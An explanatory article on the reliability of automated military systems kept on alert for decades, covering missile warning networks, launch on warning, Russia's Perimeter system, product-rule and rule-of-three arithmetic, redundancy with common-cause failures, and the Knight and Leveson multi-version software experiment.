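# The reliability of complex automated weapons kept on alert for decades

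## What these systems are and the two ways they fail

Armed forces keep some weapons, and the warning systems that serve them, ready for years or decades against an attack that may never come. If it does come, the systems have minutes or seconds to respond correctly. Engineers use the term "demand" for an occasion when a system actually has to act. A car's brakes meet thousands of demands a year, so the driver soon learns whether they work, but a nuclear missile in its silo may meet none before the air force scraps it.

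Missile-warning networks are designed to detect launches of long-range missiles. Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987) describes an American network that combined satellites, which detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket engine within seconds, with radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, which detect the missile in flight. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes around ten. Computers sort the data first because people could not do it fast enough.

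Land-based missiles on alert sit in hardened silos or on mobile launchers, with crews on duty around the clock. Their warheads must lie dormant for up to 30 years but be available immediately, according to *Sandia's Nuclear Weapons Mission*, an overview from Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons.

Missile defences are meant to destroy an incoming warhead before it lands. Sensors track the warhead, computers calculate where to intercept it, and an interceptor gets one or two chances to hit it. In the 1980s the United States planned a missile defence with many layers, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Borning judged that its software would be the most complex ever built, and that only a nuclear war could test all of it under battle conditions.

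Automatic air-defence guns and missiles protect ships, bases and troops. A crew may have only seconds to respond to a missile flying low over the sea, so a gun such as the American Phalanx can search, track and open fire by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Larger batteries such as the Patriot can leave the final decision to an operator, but this safeguard can fail. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews who held that decision still shot down two friendly aircraft.

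Mines are the simplest of the five systems and the least supervised. Landmines respond to pressure or a tripwire, and sea mines to contact or a ship's magnetic field or noise. Both fire with nobody watching, and they stay armed after the war has ended.

In all five systems, a machine does the sensing and at least part of the deciding. The systems are rarely called on to act, and then only briefly, and an error can kill many people. They differ most in how much room they leave for human judgment. A warning network's findings go up through several layers of officers, whereas a mine detonates without human review.

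### Two failures that pull against each other

Such a system can fail to act when it should, or act when it should not. In a warning network, the first failure is a missed detection, in which the network does not signal a real attack, and the second is a false alarm, in which it signals an attack that is not happening. In a weapon, the first is a dud and the second is a wrongful firing.

Nuclear weapons carry the strictest version of both requirements. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, American policymakers decided after the Second World War to rely heavily on these weapons, and wanted assurance that they would always work if called upon but never detonate through accident, breakdown, human mistake or malice. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a weapon must "always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President" and must never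 do so otherwise. Engineers still work to this "always/never" rule, according to Sandia's *Sandia’s unique role in nuclear deterrence*. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgment that meeting both halves of the rule is effectively impossible.

Changing a sensor's alarm threshold reduces either false alarms or missed launches but increases the other. Suppose a sensor scores harmless events at 0 on average and real launches at 4, with each group's scores following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the alarm threshold at 2, the sensor raises a false alarm on 2.3 per cent of harmless events and misses 2.3 per cent of launches. Raising the threshold to 3 cuts false alarms to 0.13 per cent but increases missed launches to 16 per cent. Lowering it to 1 increases false alarms to 16 per cent and cuts missed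 launches to 0.13 per cent.

For a given sensor, lowering the chance of one error raises the chance of the other. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis written at the US Naval Postgraduate School, states this as a general law, which is too strong because a better sensor, one that pushes the two averages further apart, reduces both errors. Where a sensor's threshold is set depends on which error the person setting it fears more. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry first about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry first about a missed attack because they doubt that their warning system would catch a sudden disarming strike.

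Controlling the weapons involves the same conflict. Marsh distinguishes negative control, the locks and procedures that stop anyone from firing without authority, from positive control, the ability to carry out a genuine order promptly. Each extra lock or code prevents some unauthorized launches but adds another way for an authorized launch to go wrong.

### Reliability, faults and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its task requires, for a stated time, under stated conditions. The time and conditions matter because a radar that is 99 per cent reliable over a calm day may do much worse over a month of Arctic storms. For a system kept on standby, the useful figure is usually the probability that it works when needed after a given number of years. The failure rate is the chance of failure per unit of time for a system that has not yet failed. A part with a constant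 failure rate of one in a million per hour has a little under a one per cent chance of failing in a year (8,760 hours).

A fault is a defect in a part, a program or a specification. It causes a failure only under certain conditions. A cracked seal in a stored missile is a fault, but it does not cause a failure until launch. While the part is not in use, the fault is dormant, and it goes unnoticed until someone tests the part or needs it to work.

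Faults also differ in origin. Random breakage affects one part at a time, as when a chip burns out in one computer while identical computers keep working. A design fault is present in every copy from the start, so a spare of the same design gives no protection. Real incidents often involve both. Borning classed the American false alert of June 1980 as a hardware failure coupled with bad design, since a chip broke and, because the message format had no error checks, screens showed attacking missiles. He considered errors in the specification the most pernicious, because the people who write it must foresee every circumstance in which the system will have to act.

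Safety is separate from reliability. A weapon can be safe because it never works, and a program that reliably follows a wrong specification can kill people. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, pairs "always" with reliability and "never" with safety. The American laboratories assess the two separately. Reliability concerns how likely a weapon is to produce its yield when it is supposed to, as NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* explains, while separate limits govern accidental explosion. This pairing fits warning networks less well, because part of their task is to avoid raising false alarms in peacetime. A single reliability figure would hide the difference between missed attacks and false alarms, so each needs its own figure.

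### An American missile warning in the 1980s

Marsh's thesis and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) together give a fairly full account of how a warning travelled. A satellite detected the infrared trail of a rocket. Within about 30 seconds a first report flagged a possible launch, and over the next minute and a half a fuller one gave the launch point and direction. Ground stations processed the signal and sent it to four command posts. The main post, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command. The others were the command centre in the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

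NORAD's staff then called the sensor site to ask whether it had detected a real launch. They compared the object with more than 4,000 already in space, looked for solar activity that might have caused a false satellite reading, and asked intelligence officers what they knew, including whether the other side had scheduled a test. Meanwhile, the command posts conferred at up to three levels. The counts below are totals of the yearly figures that Marsh obtained from NORAD.

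| Conference | Who took part | What they had to settle | Number, 1977–83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | Duty officers at the command posts | Whether the signal could mean a threat to North America | 17,796 routine; 999 on possible threats |
| Threat Assessment | More senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | How much confidence the warning deserved, and which forces to protect, for instance by readying bombers for take-off | 6 |
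| Missile Attack | The president and all senior personnel | How to respond | 0 |

About one conference in 3,000 went beyond the first level, and all six of those alarms were false. The filter worked, but Borning found the empty last row less reassuring. The top American conference had never met on a real warning, so its behaviour under stress was unknown. Borning also noted that neither superpower had tried its command system with both sides on high alert at once.

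The table shows Cold War practice from four decades ago. Strategic Air Command ceased to exist in 1992, and today's procedure may differ. The flight times, which determine how quickly the whole sequence must happen, have not changed because they depend on physics and geography.

### Why two kinds of sensor had to agree

Before NORAD's commander could report high confidence in an attack, two types of sensor had to confirm it. The military calls this rule dual phenomenology. Satellites detect heat and radars detect echoes from solid objects, so sunlight glinting off a cloud may trigger a false alarm from a satellite but is very unlikely to trigger one from a radar. If each sensor raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless events and misses 5 per cent of real launches, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree reduces false alarms to one in 10,000 harmless events but raises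 the share of missed launches to 9.75 per cent.

Following the rule also takes time. Marsh estimated that the radar would confirm an ICBM launch three to seven minutes after the first evaluation. If transmitting and executing a launch order took three minutes, a president would have 17 to 21 minutes to decide. For a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, the same calculation leaves at most three minutes and possibly none. Air & Space Forces Magazine stated that no significant action followed a satellite sighting until another source verified it, unless the early evidence from a single source was substantial.

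Marsh calculated that if a president acted on unconfirmed alarms, an accidental war might come after as little as a year. With a second sensor required for confirmation, two false alarms on ICBMs would overlap for long enough only about once in 19,500 years. The second figure is fragile because it assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. In all six alarms behind the calculation, the sensor site itself had seen nothing. The errors arose somewhere between the sensor and the screen, where a single fault could produce false reports from both sensors.

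### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. Marsh used the term more narrowly, for a launch based on one kind of sensor. She used "launch under attack" for a launch after two kinds of sensor indicate an attack, but still before the first explosion, and described this as American policy in 1985.

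When missiles became accurate enough to destroy silos, planners on both sides feared losing their land-based force on the ground. Launching on warning would leave the attacker hitting empty silos. A commander of Strategic Air Command also told Congress that the policy helps deter an attack, because an enemy who cannot rule out a launch on warning has to plan for one. The policy requires computers to process the sensor data and commanders to relay the order within minutes, and above all it requires the warning to be right. Borning pointed out that a country would almost certainly activate the policy only in a crisis. Waiting until then amounts to admitting that the warning system is not fully trustworthy, and it means relying on a doubtful system when caution matters most.

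Borning's dispute with the physicist Richard Garwin is about which kinds of failure to count. Garwin proposed launching about 50 missiles on the evidence of several infrared satellites, with the missiles unarmed until they received a coded command in flight. He calculated that random noise would practically never imitate the launch code. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it misleading, because it covers one random failure and leaves out everything else that can go wrong. The dangers he had in mind come from the plan's design. It gives up the second kind of sensor, and Soviet radar operators would see 50 missiles approaching and have no way to tell that they were unarmed.

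Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a reconstruction from memoirs, interviews and surviving documents. Their radars were on Soviet territory and would detect incoming missiles late, and they expected enough of the force to survive an attack. In peacetime the launch systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If warned of an attack, the leadership could send a "preliminary command" that made a launch order possible without giving one, then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Waiting would mean losing many weapons. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, enough to destroy 80 targets.

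Russian doctrine has since changed, at least on paper. In the 2020 text, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and the 2024 text extends this to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording may serve to keep an attacker guessing and that the underlying procedure has changed little. This is only an inference from unchanged geography and missions, but it is a reasonable one.

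### Perimeter

A force that waits for explosions can lose its leaders before they order a launch. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to address this risk. Work on it began in 1974 and it entered service in January 1985, according to RBC's *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, a Russian explainer. Its central components are command missiles, which carry a transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast the launch order directly to the silos as they fly. In a 1984 test, a command missile launched near Polotsk, in what is now Belarus, relayed the order to an ICBM at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, and the ICBM then struck a range in Kamchatka.

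Accounts disagree on how much of the Soviet system's launch process is automatic. Blair (1993), a former American launch officer, described the launch as automatic and warned that a mistake might trigger it. He added that American commanders had long held authority to retaliate in similar circumstances, when communications failed and nuclear explosions occurred on American soil. Horowitz and colleagues describe a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors that would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker if it detected explosions and lost contact with the General Staff. Podvig writes that a reserve command post could issue the order only if the leadership had already sent the preliminary command, explosions were confirmed, and both the leaders and the central command post were gone. Soviet documents show that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s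 but that it got too little support, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way. His account is the best documented, but even he does not know how much freedom the reserve post's operators would have.

Perimeter also affects the risk of a launch on a false alarm. Former Soviet officers, whose accounts Horowitz and colleagues summarise, said that its purpose was to calm their own leaders. Leaders who are confident that retaliation will follow even if they are killed have less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning. By making retaliation more certain ("always"), the system also makes a mistaken launch less likely ("never"), provided that its own sensors and the people who run it do not err.

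Russia's "Dead Hand" system remains in service. In September 2026, The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) relayed an investigation into the expansion of a command bunker under Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) accepted the evidence of a major upgrade but rejected the word "reactivated", because Russia had never switched the system off. He saw no sign that the work had changed the basic principles of Russian command and control.

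## How small error rates add up over parts, copies and years

Small error rates add up in a weapon force on alert because each weapon has thousands of parts, the force has many copies of the weapon, and every copy stays on alert for decades. Simple probability theory can be used to calculate the chance that something goes wrong from these numbers, but the calculation relies on assumptions that real weapons only partly satisfy.

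### A system that needs all its parts

The basic rule, now called Lusser's law, comes from German rocketry in the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1 flying bombs all exploded on the launch pad or fell into the English Channel, even though their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The builders called in Robert Lusser, who worked out how the reliability of the whole depends on the reliability of its parts. Lusser may not deserve all the credit, since *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) traces the rule to earlier V-1 work by a colleague, Erich Pieruschka.

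Suppose a system needs two parts, and each works on 90 per cent of occasions. The first part works on 90 occasions out of 100. If the parts fail independently, the second works on 90 per cent of those 90, so both work on 81. Each further part multiplies the result by its own reliability. For n parts with reliabilities r₁ to rₙ, the reliability R of the system is

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If a weapon works only when all n of its parts work, and each part works independently with probability r, the weapon works with probability R = rⁿ. A weapon with 10,000 parts, each 99.99 per cent reliable, therefore works only about 37 per cent of the time. For the weapon to work 99 per cent of the time, each part can fail only about once in a million uses.

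| Number of parts | Each part fails 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 10,000 | 1 time in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 99% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 90% |

*Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952) gave American engineers similar figures. A missile with 50 components, each 99 per cent reliable, works 60 per cent of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5 per cent of the time. Piloted aircraft could acceptably abort 5 per cent of flights, and Carhart set the same limit for missile failures. Under that limit, each component could fail 1 per cent of the time in a missile with five main components, but only 0.1 per cent of the time in a missile with 50. The limit was easier for aircraft to meet because they carried standby equipment and a copilot, whereas the failure of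 almost any component ended a missile's flight.

According to Carhart, the V-2, Germany's first long-range ballistic missile, had about 30,000 parts and a combat reliability of 75 to 80 per cent. If every part had been essential, that reliability would have required each part to fail only about once in 100,000 flights. Only two of the first 18 rockets worked, and the builders made some 62,000 changes during production. After the war, American crews fired 68 captured V-2s, of which 32, or 47 per cent, succeeded. Of the 36 failures, 23 happened during launch. The design was the same but the crews and conditions had changed, so the number of parts alone cannot explain the difference in reliability.

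### Repeated chances to fail

The same multiplication applies to a single system that has many chances to fail. If the chance of failure on each trial is p, the system gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance P of at least one failure is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive this formula for programs and then simplify it. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. The formula becomes

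P ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The product np is the average number of failures. When it is well below 1, it nearly equals the chance of at least one failure, so 1,000 trials, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, have about a one-in-1,000 chance of producing at least one. That chance is 63 per cent when np is 1 and 95 per cent when np is 3. The weapon with 10,000 parts had an np of 1, so it worked only 37 per cent of the time.

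Small error rates add up quickly in software because a program can handle many inputs in a short time. Butler and Finelli consider a control program that handles ten inputs a second on a ten-hour mission, or 360,000 inputs. To keep the chance of failure over the mission to one in a billion, the chance of failure on each input must be less than three in a million billion.

For hardware that simply waits, time takes the place of trials. If a part has a constant failure rate λ (the Greek letter lambda), the probability that it survives to time t is

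R(t) = e^(−λt)

Under the exponential failure law, a part with a failure rate of 1 per cent a year has a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years and a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50. The law leaves out ageing, so it gives a part that has survived for 40 years the same chance of failing in the next year as a new one.

### A fleet of 400 weapons over 50 years

A hypothetical force of 400 weapons kept on alert for 50 years accumulates 20,000 weapon-years. An unwanted action here means a launch or detonation that nobody ordered. The rates in the table are invented, because nobody has measured the true rate for any such weapon.

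| Unwanted actions per weapon-year | Average number in 20,000 weapon-years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% |

A single weapon with the worst of these rates would look very safe, with a one in 200 chance of an unwanted action over 50 years. Aircraft engineers usually express such rates per hour, which here gives about one in 88 million. Butler and Finelli put the threshold for ultrahigh reliability at one failure in ten million hours. This weapon's rate is nearly nine times lower, yet the fleet would still probably have an accident. A fleet whose weapons only just met the threshold would average 17 or 18 unwanted actions in 50 years. The threshold is far too lax for hundreds of weapons that never switch off, though it suits an aircraft on a flight of a few hours.

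Extra missiles make up for duds, but they also raise the chance that one will fire by mistake. In *What Reliability Means to SAC*, a talk to missile manufacturers, Anderson (1960), an officer at Strategic Air Command headquarters, imagined 200 targets that planners wanted to destroy with 95 per cent probability each. If one delivered warhead is enough to destroy a target, planners need two missiles per target, or 400 in all, when the missiles work 80 per cent of the time. They need six per target, or 1,200, when the missiles work 40 per cent of the time. But at one unwanted action per million weapon-years, 1,200 missiles have about a 6 per cent chance of at least one in 50 years, compared with 2 per cent for 400.

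### The rule of three

How much a record without accidental firings proves about a weapon's reliability depends on how many chances the weapon had to fire by mistake. If the chance of failure per trial is p, the probability of n trials without failure is about e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. If p were greater than 3/n, a record without failures would therefore have been less than 5 per cent likely. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure chance, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. After 300 trials without failure, the bound is 1 per cent. The true chance may be much lower, but it would take more than this record to establish that.

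For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so the run without failure must be longer. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives about 4,600 demands without failure as the evidence needed to show that the chance of failure is no more than one in 1,000. For one in 10,000, the number is 46,000.

If the hypothetical fleet completed its 50 years without an unwanted action, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate would be 3 in 20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 weapon-years, which is higher than the worst rate in the table. Even with a perfect record, the true rate could be high enough that the next 50 years would probably bring an unwanted action. To lower the bound to one in a million, the 400 weapons would have to go 7,500 years without one. Littlewood describes the same limit in terms of time. If a clean record is the only evidence, a system that has run for a given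 period without failure has only an even chance of running for as long again.

Very low failure rates are hard to confirm by testing. The U.S. Army's *Reliability-Maintainability* gives the example of explosive shells, which might be allowed to go off inside the gun barrel once in a million rounds. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take three million firings without a failure. Army testers instead fire a limited number of rounds at higher than normal pressure and use engineering experience to interpret the results, so their conclusion rests on judgment about how shells behave under stress rather than on a statistical bound.

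The rule also assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions. Upgrades break this assumption because a repair can introduce a new fault. For critical software, Littlewood conservatively advises treating a repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free use since the last repair. A warning computer that has run for 20 years without failure but had a software update last month would then have one month of evidence.

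When some trials fail, the same reasoning gives a range. In Anderson's example, five successes in ten missile firings mean, at 80 per cent confidence, that the true reliability is between 27 and 73 per cent. If missiles succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 firings, a planner who wanted 90 per cent confidence could count on only 65 per cent and would have to assign three missiles to a target where two had seemed enough. Anderson said Strategic Air Command did not just multiply the measured success ratios of a missile's subsystems, because each ratio had its own uncertainty and multiplying them would have left that out.

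### When parts do not fail independently

Parts that share a factory, a power supply or a cold silo tend to fail together, which engineers call positive dependence. This lowers the reliability of a system that needs only one of its parts to work, and raises that of a system that needs them all. Carhart considered a guidance system that works 75 per cent of the time. If a missile carries two and needs only one, both fail one time in 16 when failures are independent, so the missile has working guidance 94 per cent of the time. If the two always fail together, that figure drops to 75 per cent. If the missile needs both, it has working guidance 56 per cent of the time when failures are independent, and 75 per cent of the time when the two always fail together.

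Dependence between failures changes how they are distributed among missiles, but not how many there are. When failures cluster in fewer missiles, more missiles have none. Clustering therefore makes a system that needs all its parts more reliable, since one failure is as bad as ten. It makes a system with spares less reliable, because that system fails only when several parts fail at once.

The reliability of the weapon with 10,000 parts could be anywhere from zero to 99.99 per cent, depending on how failures are spread across weapons. If parts always failed together, the weapon would be as reliable as its weakest part, 99.99 per cent. This is the best case, and the one described by the saying that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. If failures were spread as evenly as possible, with exactly one broken part in every weapon, it would never work. If parts fail independently, its reliability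 is 37 per cent.

A fleet of weapons is like a system that needs all its parts, because it is safe only if every weapon avoids an unwanted launch. Suppose each of 400 weapons has a one in 10,000 chance per year of such a launch. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one launch in 50 years is 86 per cent. If the only cause is a false signal that reaches all 400 at once, that chance falls to 0.5 per cent, but the average number of unwanted launches is still two, because any accident would launch all 400 weapons. Comparing only the chance of at least one launch would therefore make the second case look much safer.

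### When rates change

The exponential law needs a constant failure rate, and many parts have one for only part of their lives. *Increasing Tube Reliability*, an article on the vacuum tubes of early electronics, describes significant numbers of failures in the early hours, many from bad welds and short circuits, and survival that follows an exponential curve after 2,500 hours of operation. Wear and decay can raise the rate again late in life.

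The chance that a weapon or fleet will fail depends on the sum of its yearly failure rates, so applying a rate measured in one period to another introduces errors. Early defects make the estimate too high for later years, while ageing makes it too low. Suppose a fleet's rate of unwanted actions is one per million weapon-years for the first 25 years and one per 10,000 for the next 25. Projecting the early rate over all 50 years would give a 2 per cent chance of an unwanted action, but the true chance is 64 per cent. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing rate also makes testing harder, because testers must estimate it separately for each age of interest.

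### When faults and failures do not match

*Failure of Complex Equipment* (1953) examines the consequences of assuming that equipment fails "when, and only when" one of its parts fails. This assumption does not always hold, because equipment can keep working after a part fails or stop working while every part is still sound.

Equipment often keeps working after a part fails, because the part was unimportant or the crew found a way around it. The product rule is too pessimistic when it ignores this. Lusser announced from his calculations that the Apollo programme would not reach the Moon. According to Jones, cautious failure rates for the parts had produced a tiny and incorrect probability of success, and NASA responded by relying less on numerical reliability analysis.

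Software faults also vary greatly in how often they cause failures. Littlewood reports data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to how often one machine will fail. Such rare faults matter more across many machines. If every weapon in the hypothetical fleet had the same fault, triggered as rarely as those in the IBM systems, it would cause about four failures in 20,000 weapon-years.

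The second half of the assumption fails in a more dangerous way, because it makes a system look more reliable than it is. A system can fail even when every part works, because of a design fault, a wrong specification or a crew's mistake, and the product rule leaves all of these out. Nieberding and his co-authors examined databases of past launch-vehicle failures and found that faulty human interactions were the main root cause, ahead of weak components. In slides on the same research, NASA engineers reported that existing methods had predicted higher reliability than launch vehicles achieved. Missile analysts had recognised part of this problem by 1954, when *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability* argued that laboratory tests of parts cannot practically reproduce the mixture of stresses in flight, and that firing whole missiles gives more useful estimates.

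Calculated failure rates can differ greatly from recorded ones. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, whom Jones quotes, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. A safety officer instead counted past rocket flights and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about one in 25. Those rockets carried no crew, so the count was not a fair forecast for the shuttle, but it did include failures from every cause.

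Multiplying part reliabilities does not forecast how a real weapon will perform, because the result may be too high or too low by an amount nobody knows in advance. The arithmetic is more trustworthy for working out what reliability a weapon must achieve. The chance of at least one unwanted action in a given period is never greater than the average number expected in that period, whether or not the failures are independent. If a fleet of 400 weapons averages one unwanted action per two million weapon-years, its chance of having one in 50 years is at most 1 per cent, even if rates change and weapons share faults. Showing from experience alone that the weapons meet this requirement would take six million weapon-years without an unwanted action, or 15,000 years for this fleet.

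## Redundancy and failures with a shared cause

When engineers cannot make a single piece of equipment reliable enough, they often install two or three and design the system to survive the loss of one. This practice is called redundancy, and each complete chain from sensor to output that could do the job alone is called a channel. Extra channels protect well against random breakage but much less against faults that all the channels share.

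### Duplicate channels and voting

Suppose one channel misses a real attack with probability m and calls for action on a harmless event with probability f. If either of two independent channels can trigger action, the system misses an attack only when both miss it, with probability m². It acts on a harmless event when either channel calls for action, with probability 2f − f², nearly double the rate for one channel. If both channels must agree, as in the rule for satellites and radars, the probability of acting on a harmless event falls to f² and the probability of missing an attack rises to 2m − m².

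A third channel and a majority vote reduce both errors. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, derive the formula for a two-out-of-three vote. Three channels form three pairs, and each pair fails together with probability p², which gives 3p². That sum counts the case where all three fail three times instead of once, so 2p³ must come off:

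P = 3p² − 2p³

The table assumes independent channels that each make either error once in 1,000 times.

| Arrangement | Missed attacks per million attacks | Wrongful actions per million harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two may trigger action | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both of two must agree | 1,999 | 1 |
| Two out of three must agree | 3 | 3 |

The voter that compares the channels can also fail. If it fails once in 100,000 demands, it adds ten failures per million demands, more than three times as many as the channels cause.

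Voting improves reliability only while each channel is more likely to work than not. Without repairs, a channel with a constant failure rate of 2 per cent a year has an 82 per cent chance of working after ten years, and a group of three that needs two working channels has a 91 per cent chance. After 50 years, the single channel has a 37 per cent chance and the group has a 31 per cent chance. Crews can avoid this reversal by testing the channels and replacing a failed one before a second one fails.

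### The beta factor

All these formulas assume that channels fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause, such as a damaged cable duct or a technician who repeats a mistake, disables several supposedly separate channels.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to include these failures. It assumes that a fraction β (the Greek letter beta) of each channel's failures come from causes that disable every channel at once, and that the rest are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, two channels fail together with probability

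P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables both, shared causes produce 50 joint failures per million demands and coincidence produces about 0.9, so joint failures are about 51 times as frequent.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Failures per million demands, one working channel of two is enough | One working channel of three is enough |
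|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A third channel makes the system 1,000 times more reliable if the channels fail independently, but it makes almost no difference if 5 per cent of each channel's failures have shared causes (a β of 5 per cent), because those causes disable the third channel too. In that case, the money for a third channel would be better spent on finding and removing the shared causes.

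The model requires a value for β, which analysts can estimate from records of joint failures where many similar machines have run for years, but a rarely used weapon has few such records. The model also assumes that every shared cause disables all the channels, whereas a real one may disable only two out of three.

Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can make a system seem far more reliable than it is. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. If their errors are independent, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

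Testing may not reveal whether programs fail independently. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

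For software faults, two copies of one program have a β of 100 per cent. Identical learned models across a fleet of weapons have the same problem. One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the computer takes the majority answer. The method assumes that programs written independently will fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a small missile-defence problem from an aerospace company, without discussing the work with one another. Each version had to examine up to 100 simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.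 Every version passed 200 random tests before the experimenters ran it on one million more and checked its answers against a 28th program that had been through several million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 per million tests. If failures had been independent, these individual rates would have led to two or more programs failing together on about 126 tests. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such tests. The discrepancy was far larger for three or more programs, which would have been expected to fail together on fewer than one test but did so on 704. Eight programs failed together on two tests.

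### Why hard inputs defeat separate teams

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. For one condition, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. Three points do if the angle measured at one of them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another of them failed. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

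The programmers had made these mistakes without copying one another. Their answers to a questionnaire confirmed that they had found the same parts of the problem difficult. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs.

David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee published a mathematical model of this effect in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Averaged over all inputs, one program fails with probability E[θ]. On any particular input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)², so their average joint failure probability is

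E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the figure for independent failures. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much inputs differ in difficulty and is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each team's program has a one in ten chance of failing on a hard input, and no program fails on the rest. One program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent. This happens even though the teams worked separately, because the same inputs are hard for both programs.

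### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had developed N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students on a course, that the problem was small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that nobody had imposed a rigorous development method. They argued that better practice would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also cited a UCLA project that produced six programs in six languages, in which identical faults had been rare.

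In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered these points in 1990. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and these programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA project had counted identical faults rather than joint failures, though programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. Its 64-page specification also dictated the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

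More testing might not have solved the problem either. Knight and Leveson cite a separate study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They suggest that people who write tests overlook the same difficult cases as people who write programs.

A repeat of the experiment gave stronger evidence that the programs did not fail independently. Eckhardt, at NASA, led a group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, and they ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that the success of redundancy in hardware does not show that it will work in software, because physical wear can cause independent failures but design faults may not.

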